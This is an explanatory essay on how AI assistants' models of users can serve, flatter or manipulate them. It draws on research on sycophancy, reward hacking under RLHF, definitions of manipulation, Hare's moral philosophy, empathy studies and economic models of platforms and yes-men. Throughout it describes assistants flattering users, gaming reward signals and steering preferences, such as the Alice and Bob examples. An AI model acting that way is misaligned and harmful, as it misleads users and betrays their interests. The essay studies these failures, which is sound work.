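# How accurate models of what people want can be used to flatter, persuade or exploit them

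## What is a user model, and how does serving someone differ from flattering or manipulating them?

A user model is what an AI system infers and represents about a particular user: their traits, knowledge, beliefs and wants. The systems discussed here are mostly chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce language from very large bodies of text. These programs form inferences about their users without being told to. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who mentions the Eiffel Tower, later asks for the exchange rate of the US dollar, and gets an answer in euros. That answer helps if the person lives in France, but not if they were there on holiday. Researchers call it personalisation when a system changes a reply because of who the user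 is or seems to be.

The same knowledge of a person can be used to serve, flatter or manipulate them. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to review her plan for a bakery, and her earlier messages show that she is proud of it and dreads criticism. The plan is weak because it needs about twice as many customers as the street is likely to bring. A tactful, honest review would begin with the parts that hold up, say plainly that the customer numbers are a problem, and suggest a way to check them. A second reply might call the plan impressive and ready for the bank. A third might dwell on how harshly banks treat first-time applicants, then offer a paid review service to spare her the embarrassment. Her pride and fear shape all three replies. A more accurate user model would make the review kinder, the praise more welcome and the sales pitch harder to resist, so accuracy alone does not determine which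 reply she gets.

### User models and reward models

The phrase "preference model" can mean either the part of a user model that covers one person's wants or a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to score replies. A reward model may take in the baker's messages along with the reply, but its score predicts what raters in general prefer.

Reward models matter because they are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two or more replies to the same message, and people pick the one they like better. Developers train the reward model on many such choices, usually so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one reply to the other. The language model then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Characterizing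 Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system trained this way without constraints probably has an incentive to win raters' approval by any means, including giving wrong answers in an authoritative tone. "Incentive" here means only that the behaviour raises the reward.

Choi and colleagues observe that an accurate user model helps a language model earn reward legitimately, but also helps it with reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

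### Four things a system might aim at

"What the user wants" is ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow, from literal instructions to moral values. For a single user, four targets adapted from that list are enough: what she says she wants, what she will approve of now, what she would approve of if she were informed, and what is good for her.

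The baker says she wants feedback, which could mean many things. Literal obedience is a poor way to handle even clearer requests; Gabriel cites King Midas, who suffered because he got exactly what he asked for. Praise will win the baker's immediate approval. Immediate approval is the easiest target to measure, through ratings, clicks and return visits, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that existing alignment work relies heavily on such evidence. But people want things that harm them, sometimes want things that harm others, and scale down their wishes to fit poor circumstances.

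If the baker knew that her customer numbers were impossible, she would presumably approve of the honest review. But nobody can observe that informed preference directly, so someone has to estimate it by correcting the preferences she actually shows. It may also differ from what is good for her, because well-informed people can still want what is bad for them. Perhaps she would do better to keep her present job, even if she would choose otherwise knowing all the facts. An assistant that steered her toward keeping it for that reason would avoid flattery but would be paternalistic.

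Experimental evidence suggests that approval now can diverge from the other targets. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. Participants rated replies that took the user's side about 9% higher in quality, but those replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The experiments measured stated intentions and did not track later behavior.

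### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means fitting a reply to the user's views or self-image at the expense of truth or sound judgment. Earlier definitions were narrower. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces them from a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, about models that repeat back a user's preferred answers, to the now popular definition by Sharma and colleagues, a tendency to match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. The later definition fits a model that agrees when a user insists that Nice is the capital of France, but it fits the baker's case less well because the baker may have asserted nothing false.

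*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that does cover her. A reply is sycophantic if three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference, a view of herself), the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or necessary correction. The tactful review adapts its tone to her pride but keeps the substance, so it is not sycophantic. The empty praise is sycophantic because it leaves out the customer numbers. The last condition is the hardest to apply, because someone has to judge how much softening is too much. Li and colleagues have so far tried the test only in a pilot of 48 items.

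In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is being overly affirming or flattering about the user and their actions, while perspective sycophancy is slanting an explanation towards the user's own viewpoint. An assistant showing perspective sycophancy might describe the same news story in liberal terms to one reader and in conservative terms to another, without endorsing either view. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that how much of this behaviour is excessive is a normative question, and there is no sharp line between perspective sycophancy and ordinary personalisation.

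A reply can show agreement sycophancy even when it contradicts the user. Cheng and colleagues, who use the broader term "social sycophancy", give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. Replying that the user did what was right for them contradicts the user but also flatters them.

Whether praise counts as flattery depends heavily on who receives it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure praise against what the situation warrants. Let V be the quality of the user's contribution and E the quality one would expect from that user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For each type of praise (of the person, the effort or the result), the warranted amount is

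W = α · σ(β₀ + β(V − E))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and α, β₀ and β are constants that the researchers fit to human judgments. Warranted praise rises as the user exceeds expectations and levels off below α. Only praise beyond W counts as excessive. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who gets a sum right, and it is too much for an engineer.

By this measure, 15.1% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise. Claude's rate varied widely by subject and was 0.3% on chemistry questions but 41.9% on moral reasoning. A business plan, like a moral question, has no answer key, so the rate for business plans is probably closer to the moral reasoning figure. The threshold for excessive praise is also partly a matter of judgment. Two veteran schoolteachers with no training in the method agreed only moderately with the researchers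 about which replies went too far (an average kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The term E in the formula is part of a user model. A system with no estimate of what to expect from the baker cannot distinguish encouraging her from flattering her. If its estimate is wrong, it will misjudge how much praise to give her, even if its developers have trained it to praise fairly.

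### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion in the broad sense is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes rational persuasion as offering reasons that the other person can evaluate. Few people object to that. Definitions of manipulation vary much more, and the differences affect which cases count as manipulation.

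Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. They were writing about online targeting, and they stress that personal data reveal an individual's own fears and hopes as well as the biases most people share. A good user model contains this kind of information.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this account, the process of manipulation is always harmful, even if it fails or leaves the person no worse off. The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause,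 significant harm.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition. They set out four axes along which definitions differ, and find a problem with each:

- Incentives: does training reward the system for changing people? A system may never act on such an incentive, and it may also manipulate without one, by imitating manipulative text.
- Intent: does the influence come from something like planning for its effect? A definition without intent takes in accidents. A definition with it depends on something that researchers have no agreed way to measure.
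- Covertness: how far is the person unaware of the attempt? This looks like a precondition to them, but users are ignorant of many things about an AI system, and it is unclear which of these matter.
- Harm: does the influence leave the person worse off? Any answer involves contested values. A program that orders maths exercises changes its pupils' beliefs by design, and is useful for that reason.

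Covertness is the most disputable criterion for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the strategy, but that description doesn't fit a teenager nagging for a new phone very well. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation doesn't solve the problem, because a graphic warning about smoking works on people's feelings and is not obviously manipulative.

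The most workable definition of manipulation is therefore influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, usually covertly. Secrecy is strong evidence of manipulation but not a requirement. Influence stops being persuasion when its success no longer depends on reasons that survive the person's own scrutiny. If the assistant tells the baker that its operator sells a review service, what it costs and which faults it would address, that is persuasion, even though the operator profits. Exaggerating the cruelty of banks because she frightens easily would be manipulation, even if the service turned out to be worth the money. A definition based only on concealment can miss this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which might not cover the exaggerated pitch if the assistant disclosed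 its commercial motive.

Flattery and manipulation overlap but are not the same. Empty praise may only tell the baker what she hoped to hear, but it becomes a tool of manipulation when it is meant to make her more willing to buy.

### The informed-endorsement test

Choi and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb: personalisation is likely legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. If the baker knew what the system had inferred about her and how that had shaped the reply, she would probably accept gentle wording chosen because she fears criticism, but she would hardly accept silence about the customer numbers for the same reason. The test also allows non-rational influence that the user endorses, as when a smoker asks for frightening pictures, and uncritical encouragement for an evening if someone knowingly asks for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related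 idea when it describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs.

But influence can change what a person endorses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries makes her more satisfied than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly but satisfied, and she approves of what the assistant did, though it might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

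In a second example, a system can at each step either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, two exposures break even and three total +100, so the best policy over any run longer than two steps is to convert him. Scoring every exposure by his original preferences prevents this. However, the same rule would keep a Bob who started as a conspiracy theorist in that state, even if he later came to want something else.

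Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person should judge, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal rules out any policy that some version of the person would consider worse than the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. They liken standard RLHF to letting the final version judge, because raters compare replies after reading them, when any flattery or false authority has already affected their judgment. The mathematics can't identify the right judge either, because the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. Education, for example, changes what people value, and they often endorse the change only afterwards.

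A partial remedy is to ask people twice, first what influence they want and later whether they approve of the change. Alice's assistant would fail on her first answer, whatever she said in the second. Carroll and colleagues raised this remedy for recommender systems in their 2023 paper on manipulation and recognized its limits. A company that asks users how much time they want to spend on its platform next month has a commercial interest in the answer.

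## Does understanding what a person wants bring concern for that person?

Someone who knew exactly what another person hoped for and feared might find it hard to cheat them. If that were true of every agent, an accurate user model would come with a motive to serve the user, and developers could make their systems kinder by making them better at understanding people. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare gave the classic argument for such a link in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that anyone who fully understands other people's preferences, and who thinks morally, will weigh those preferences equally with their own.

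### Hare's argument

Hare's example concerns a motorist who can park only by moving someone else's bicycle, which its owner would mildly dislike. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral judgements are prescriptions. If the motorist sincerely says "I ought to move the bicycle", he wants it moved and will move it if he can.
2. They are also universal. Whatever he prescribes here he must prescribe for every exactly similar situation, including an imaginary one in which he is the cyclist, with the cyclist's character and desires. Hare calls this universalizability.
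3. To find out whether he can accept that, the motorist must represent to himself what it would be like to be the cyclist.
4. If he does so fully, he acquires a preference of his own, exactly as strong as the cyclist's, against moving the bicycle in the imaginary situation.
5. He now has two opposed preferences, and he treats them as he would if the bicycle were his own and a nuisance to move. The stronger one wins.

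The cyclist's dislike is mild, so the motorist may go ahead. By the same reasoning, the motorist could not go ahead if the cyclist needed the bicycle at once to reach a hospital.

The fourth step matters most here because it moves from knowledge to motivation. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, examines the two statements Hare connects. The first is a prediction that, in her position, I would want x to happen, with strength S. The second is that I now want, with strength S, x to happen in the case where I am in her position. Hare maintains that nobody can know the first unless the second is true. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, discussing the argument in 1988, named this principle Conditional Reflection.

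### Does knowing a preference mean sharing it?

People can often predict a desire without sharing it. A man may know that after three drinks he would want a fourth, and hope now that nobody gives it to him. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives a starker example. He knows that if he were a sadist he would want to cause pain, but this does not make him want pain to follow if he ever becomes one. He concludes that Hare's principle, that knowing what we would want in a situation involves wanting it now for that situation, needs qualifying, and that it may be a demand of rationality instead of a conceptual truth. Hare could answer that he meant only preferences that survive full information and logical criticism, but a well-informed sadist's preferences might survive both. Gibbard thought it an empirical question whether some rational preferences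 fall outside the principle, while Hare replied that it was a question of meaning.

Hare traced the link between knowing and wanting to the meaning of the word "I". To call someone "I" is partly to describe that person and partly to express a special concern that their preferences should be satisfied. A woman who thinks of tomorrow's dental patient as herself already wants that patient not to suffer. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this conflicts with Hare's earlier work on prescribing. To prescribe is to tell someone to make something the case, and Hare had conceded that words such as "good" do not do this inside an if-clause. A person who entertains the conditional "If I were in that situation, I would prefer..." tells nobody to do anything. The link may still hold for most people, but then it is a fact about human self-concern, which other agents might lack.

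Hare also defended his view by claiming the link only for knowledge "in the sense of 'know' that moral thinking demands". He wrote that someone can say the words "I shall be wanting not to be whipped" without really thinking what it would be like, and that the thought is complete only when the desire is present. He held that people learn what others want from testimony and from analogy with their own experience, and that imagination only represents what they have already learned. A system could therefore predict every choice the baker will make and, on Hare's terms, might still not know what it is like to be her.

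If knowing what someone wants means predicting it correctly, a person can know it without having any matching desire. Knowledge could instead be defined to include that desire, but then no degree of predictive accuracy would guarantee such knowledge, so accuracy still wouldn't ensure concern.

### From an imaginary self to an actual person

Even a complete representation leaves a gap, because the new preference concerns an imaginary situation. Rabinowicz illustrates this with a lecturer who would like to cycle to a meeting while two students, John and Mary, wait and would like him to drive. Give his preference for cycling a strength of +4 and theirs −3 and −2. The sum is −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell him to take the car. (Hare assumes that such strengths are comparable between people, which many philosophers dispute.)

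Under Conditional Reflection, the lecturer now has three preferences: +4 about the actual situation, −3 about an imaginary one in which he is John, and −2 about another in which he is Mary. These preferences do not conflict. If he cycles, he satisfies the first and frustrates neither of the others, because he is not John or Mary. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem and credits it to G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson.

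Universalizability is supposed to close the gap by requiring one answer for all three situations. Hare's method is to extend one preference to the other situations and see whether it survives there. That works for two people but fails for three, because +4 beats −3 in one imaginary situation and −2 in the other, and the students' preferences never get to combine. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair. The lecturer should replace (+4, −3, −2) with a uniform set (x, x, x) that lies as close to it as possible. If closeness means ordinary Euclidean distance, he minimises

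(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)²

and the solution is the average, x = −1/3, so he drives. The answer depends on the measure of distance, however. With the sum of absolute differences, the solution for three people is the middle value instead. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, which favours the act, while the middle value is 0, which is neutral. Rabinowicz finds no decisive reason for preferring the measure that gives the utilitarian result.

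The choice of measure hardly matters for a would-be exploiter. The repair helps only with someone who has already agreed to look for a single answer that holds whichever position he is in, and knowing about John and Mary does not make him agree to that.

The philosopher Zeno Vendler suggested a way around the problem. He argued that imagining being John means viewing the actual situation from another perspective, without moving to a different situation. The preferences would then concern the same event and conflict directly. Rabinowicz replies that this undermines the earlier step, Conditional Reflection, which is plausible because people care about themselves in whatever circumstances they might be in. He doubts that this care extends to a case in which "I" is no longer the person they are. Hare wrote in answer to Vendler that he cares whether this "I" suffers but may not care whether another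 one does.

Anyone can also refuse to make moral judgements. In his earlier book *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare described a creditor who can send his debtor to prison and who himself owes money to a third man. If the creditor says "I ought to imprison him", he must accept that his own creditor should imprison him too. If he says only "I will imprison him", there may be no reply to him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* notes. The 1981 argument can be avoided in the same way. Hare thought that a prudent person would usually choose to be moral, but that is a claim about self-interest, and it gives no reason to be moral to an agent that benefits from exploiting people.

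### The con artist and the sadist

A con artist who uses the baker's fear of banks to sell her a worthless service profits from understanding her. Hare could reply that he only predicts what she will do, and that if he fully represented to himself what it is like to lose one's savings to a fraud, he would become averse to it. Perhaps some con artists avoid thinking about their victims for this reason. But he would be averse to being cheated himself if he were the baker. He can feel that aversion fully and still cheat her, because he is not the baker and doesn't care whether he ought to cheat her.

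The sadist is a harder case for Hare because we cannot so easily accuse him of failing to imagine what his victim feels. His pleasure depends on the victim's suffering, and he would be disappointed to learn that the victim felt nothing. If asked whether he would want the same treatment in the victim's place, with the victim's feelings, he can sincerely answer that he would hate it. Conditional Reflection is true of him, yet he continues to hurt the victim. His case is therefore consistent with the principle, but it is a counterexample to the idea that the principle protects anyone.

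Hare's best reply is that the sadist cannot claim he *ought* to continue. That claim would also have to hold if he were the victim, and the victim's aversion will normally be stronger than the sadist's enjoyment. In 1963 Hare had allowed for a "fanatic" who would accept even his own suffering for the sake of an ideal. By 1981 he thought he had solved this problem by giving an ideal only as much weight as the preferences behind it. His reply may show that the sadist makes a moral error, but a sadist who makes no moral claims commits none of the inconsistencies Hare describes.

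### Cognitive and affective empathy

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what others think and feel, from affective empathy, sharing what they feel. Two recent meta-analyses found that psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness and manipulation, is associated with significant deficits in both, with somewhat larger ones in affective empathy. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites these findings against the popular theory that psychopathic people understand others normally, and so can charm and manipulate them, but do not feel with them. Psychopathy has long seemed the clearest case of cognitive empathy without affective empathy, an idea that *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023) traces to early clinical descriptions of people who understood emotional information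 but did not use it to guide their behaviour.

Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, which pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples that scored higher in psychopathy were 0.40 standard deviations lower in affective empathy and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy. Callous traits correlated between −0.34 and −0.46 with affective empathy, and about −0.26 with cognitive empathy. With gaps of this size, the groups overlap a great deal, and the results do not fit the idea that people high in psychopathy understand others perfectly but feel nothing for them.

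Some of the apparent deficit in understanding may come from how researchers measure it. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) used both a questionnaire and a performance test. On the questionnaire, people with more psychopathic traits rated themselves lower in both cognitive empathy (a correlation of −0.55) and affective empathy (−0.39), after controls for age and gender. On the test, the correlation for affective empathy was similar, at −0.35. The correlation for cognitive empathy was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, so people with more psychopathic traits were not measurably worse at reading others.

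A 2022 study of prisoners, *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, supports the same conclusion. Prisoners' scores on a test of recognising mental states from photographs of eyes were not significantly correlated with their total psychopathy scores (r = 0.09). But naming an emotion in a photograph is much easier than knowing what someone wants, and a null result on one test cannot show that psychopathy leaves understanding of other people intact in general.

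*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found that Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others for gain, correlated −0.29 with affective empathy but only −0.09 with cognitive empathy. Narcissism correlated −0.13 with affective empathy and had no significant link to cognitive empathy. Manipulative people thus seem to understand others about as well as most people do, and these figures don't support the idea that they are unusually good at it.

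Campos and colleagues found the reverse of the psychopathic pattern in groups with antisocial behaviour. Cognitive empathy was 0.43 standard deviations lower in these groups, while affective empathy was only 0.11 lower. Nearly normal affective empathy evidently did not prevent the behaviour. Some people may harm others partly because they misread them, and better understanding might help in those cases, although correlations cannot establish that.

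These results do not refute Hare. Sharing another person's feeling is different from wanting something for oneself if one were in that person's place, and Hare could deny that unfeeling people fully know what others want. But cognitive empathy is the human ability most like a user model, and how much of it people have is partly independent of how much concern they feel for others.

A person who knows what the baker wants also needs a reason to use that knowledge for her benefit. That reason could be concern for her, a commitment to treating her fairly, or self-interest. A shopkeeper who cares nothing for his customers, for example, may serve them well because he needs them to come back.

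## When does better knowledge of a person help them, and when does it harm them?

A shopkeeper who serves customers well only to keep their business has a reason to do so as long as they notice bad service and go elsewhere. If they noticed only years later, or never, he could use what he knows about them to sell them whatever looked best when they bought it. Economists have studied when a better-informed seller or adviser helps people, and a small invented example illustrates most of the idea.

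### Three possible replies

Suppose an assistant can send the baker one of three replies about her plan. Each reply has a true value to her and an immediate appeal, which is how much she will like it on first reading.

| Reply | True value | Immediate appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest review | 8 | 6 |
| Vague review | 5 | 7 |
| Empty praise | 2 | 9 |

Suppose a system can send a person either empty praise, worth 2 to her, or an honest review, worth 8. If it knows nothing about her and picks at random, she gets 5 on average. If it can predict what will appeal to her and is rewarded for her immediate approval, it sends the praise. If it is instead rewarded for her verdict after the appeal has worn off, and can predict that verdict, it sends the review.

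Prediction is rarely perfect. If the system predicts correctly with probability q and otherwise picks at random, she receives 5 − 3q on average under immediate approval and 5 + 3q under the later verdict. Greater accuracy therefore lowers her average under immediate approval by as much as it raises it under the later verdict.

A reward can also mix true value and appeal. With weight w on value and 1 − w on appeal, the honest review scores 6 + 2w, the vague review 7 − 2w and the praise 9 − 7w. The praise scores highest when w is below one third, and the honest review does when w is above it. The vague review never scores highest. A small change in w near one third can therefore move her from the worst reply to the best.

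If the honest review were also the most appealing, choosing the reply she would approve of most would give her that review, and better predictions of her approval would help her. The harm depends on a mismatch between how appealing the available replies are and how valuable they are, which formal work on RLHF expresses as a covariance.

Whether better knowledge helps the baker also depends on what the system has learned about her. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) studies online intermediaries that steer people towards products they are likely to buy. It finds that when people misjudge offers, steering based on good information about their mistakes is typically harmful, and sometimes extremely so. An assistant can give the baker better advice if it knows she wants a shop she can run alone, but knowing that she mistakes a confident tone for expertise is mostly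 useful for misleading her.

### Products that look better than they are

Information about people's mistakes can sometimes help them. In the model in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), whether this information helps or harms them depends on how long a mistake lasts.

A platform has several products and offers a user one at a time, at a price. Each product is either good, worth 1 to her, or bad, worth 0. She starts with an estimate of the chance that each is good, and she watches for bad news about a product while she uses it. Only bad products produce bad news, so a single piece proves that a product is bad. Bad news about a bad product normally arrives at rate γ, so she learns that it is bad after using it for an average time of 1/γ.

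Some bad products start out "glossy", though. Early wins in a mobile game, or costs that arrive late, can mask the bad news until the gloss fades, which happens at rate ρ. A glossy product therefore takes 1/ρ + 1/γ on average to expose. The online appendix gives the chance that it has produced no bad news by time t:

(γe^(−ρt) − ρe^(−γt)) / (γ − ρ)

Suppose bad news takes a month on average to come out once nothing masks it (γ = 1). If gloss lasts two weeks on average (ρ = 2), a glossy product has about a 10% chance of going three months without being exposed. If gloss lasts ten months on average (ρ = 0.1), the chance is about 82%.

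The user knows that glossy products exist, so she is cautious about good impressions, but her confidence still grows while no bad news comes. If μ is her current estimate of the probability that the product is good, and λ is her estimate of the probability that it is glossy if it is bad, then μ rises at the rate μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ. The platform always charges her μ, the most she is willing to pay, so the price rises with her confidence.

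Acemoglu and colleagues compare two settings. In the first, before AI, the platform knows only what the user knows. It offers the product she rates highest until bad news arrives, then moves to the next. In the second, the platform has data on how similar people behaved, so it can tell which products will start out glossy for her. This indirectly reveals quality, because only bad products are glossy in the model. The results also hold if gloss is just more common among bad products.

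An example with two products, one glossy and one not, shows how the platform uses this knowledge. The user gives each product a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products start out glossy. The platform knows that the glossy one is bad. By Bayes' rule, it puts the other's chance of being good at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or two thirds, because the absence of gloss counts in its favour. A platform that could not see gloss would have to pick blindly and start her on a good product one time in three.

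If gloss lasts long enough, the informed platform offers her the glossy product. She gets no bad news for a long while, so she grows more confident and pays more and more for something worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the manipulation effect. If gloss fades quickly, she would soon stop buying the glossy product, so the platform offers the other one, and her chance of starting with a good product doubles to two thirds. They call this the helpfulness effect. Either effect can outweigh a modest preference of hers, so the platform may offer a glossy product that she rates lower or withhold one that she rates higher.

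They prove three general results:

- When gloss fades fast enough, the platform's information raises both its profits and the user's expected welfare.
- When gloss lasts long enough, profits still rise, but the user's welfare falls, and so does the total for both.
- When gloss lasts, and the user sees little difference between the products at the outset, adding another product makes her worse off once the platform already has enough of them.

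More choice does harm in the last case because it gives the platform more chances to find a glossy product. With the figures above, each product has a one in four chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. A new product might also be a good one, which is why the result holds only if there are already a minimum number of products.

The platform's goal is profit in every case, unlike the goal of the system in the three-reply example. Whether the user gains or loses depends on how long she can stay deceived. The theorems cover only very short and very long gloss. What counts as long depends partly on how heavily the platform discounts later profits.

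### What if the user knows?

Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their model that the user does not realise the platform can see gloss. She learns correctly from her own experience but draws no conclusions from what the platform chooses to offer. They think this is realistic because most people do not understand what companies can infer from data about others like them.

If she did realise it, she might become suspicious of any offer except the product she already rates highest. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this is one possible equilibrium, in which the platform could not use its information. Her suspicion would protect her when gloss lasts, but it would harm her when gloss fades quickly, because she would refuse to be steered away from a bad product that she rates too highly.

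An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), leaves open whether people will adapt as they get used to such platforms. According to the paper, telling them about manipulation probably wouldn't change their behaviour much. But the Brookings Institution's summary of that version treats users correcting their mistakes quickly as equivalent to a product's gloss fading quickly. So people may not need to understand the platform's methods if they can find out sooner that a product is bad.

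There is some evidence that users take a chatbot's slant into account. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to forecast a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then chatted with an AI for about three minutes. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this convergence shrank, but the two groups did not end up significantly further apart than without a chat.

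Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people use the information in the advice and discount the flattery they expect. If the baker knows that an assistant adds two points to every score, she can read a nine as a seven, and she will be misled only if it flatters her more than she is used to. People who used AI tools at least weekly showed more convergence, which fits this account, although frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

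Longer conversations could be more dangerous. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user over 100 rounds of conversation. In each round she stated an opinion, the chatbot picked a piece of evidence to show her, and she updated her belief. When the chatbot always picked or invented whatever best supported her stated opinion, and she assumed it was impartial, she became at least 99% sure of a falsehood in half of the simulations. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic made this rarer but did not prevent it, even when the chatbot could state only truths.

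Chandra and colleagues compare this to a prosecutor who can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty, the prosecutor can design an investigation that clears 40 innocent people and implicates everyone else. The judge will then convict 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent.

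These findings are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had to allow for a familiar slant in a short chat. The simulated user has to judge how far to trust the chatbot while still working out the answer to her question, and her growing conviction influences what it shows her next. The experiment is the better guide to how people react to ordinary advice, but the simulation gives reason to doubt that awareness alone would protect them over many rounds.

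### The yes-man problem

Advice can also go wrong when the person judging it wants the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective performance evaluations. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in a blog post, *Why Yes Men*.

A boss wants to know some number X, such as how many customers a new shop would attract in a day. An employee can estimate X, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss has her own, rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn X, she can judge his answer only by how close it comes to B.

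This works well as long as the employee knows nothing about B. The boss's estimate, B, is X plus some random error, so the employee's best guess at B is the same as his best guess at X. He therefore earns most by working hard and reporting honestly.

The trouble begins when he can find out what she thinks. Let m be his honest estimate of X and h a hint about B, and let w, between 0 and 1, measure how reliable the hint is. If his penalty grows with the square of the distance between his report and B, his best report is

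(1 − w)m + wh

Suppose his own estimate is 100 customers and the hint suggests that hers is 200. He reports 100 if the hint is worthless (w = 0) and 150 if it is moderately reliable (w = 0.5). If he knows her opinion exactly (w = 1), he reports 200 and has no reason to do any work, because his own estimate no longer affects his pay.

Here w is the accuracy of the employee's model of his boss. As w rises, he tells her less about the shop. The boss wants a good estimate and doesn't enjoy flattery, but she has no better standard than her own opinion for judging what he tells her. A chatbot user who rates an answer by whether it sounds right to her is in much the same position.

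One possible cure is to weaken the incentive. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to avoid incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, though it then loses the effort that such pay would have encouraged. He also expects firms with this problem to make more of their decisions centrally.

Hanson points out that a boss in this model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment. If the baker hid her hopes and circumstances from an assistant in the same way, it couldn't fit its advice to her as well. Hanson adds that real bosses usually make their views plain, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

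Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that a firm must choose between effort and honesty, showing that optimally designed "integrity contracts" can secure both. If they are right, subjective judgement leads to conformity only under badly designed contracts.

The most obvious cure is to check the AI's answers against the facts, but how well this works depends on which answers people check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company whose AI is less reliable on the user's question than the company advertises. The company wants the user to believe the AI is as reliable as advertised, and gains nothing directly from agreeing with her.

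If the baker checks every answer with the same probability, the company's best policy is to have its AI exaggerate how much it disagrees with her. A reliable source relies more on its own evidence and less on what people already believe, so its answers tend to be further from her opinion. A less reliable AI can imitate this by exaggerating. For example, if she expects 200 customers and the AI's best estimate is 100, it might say 80. More frequent checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

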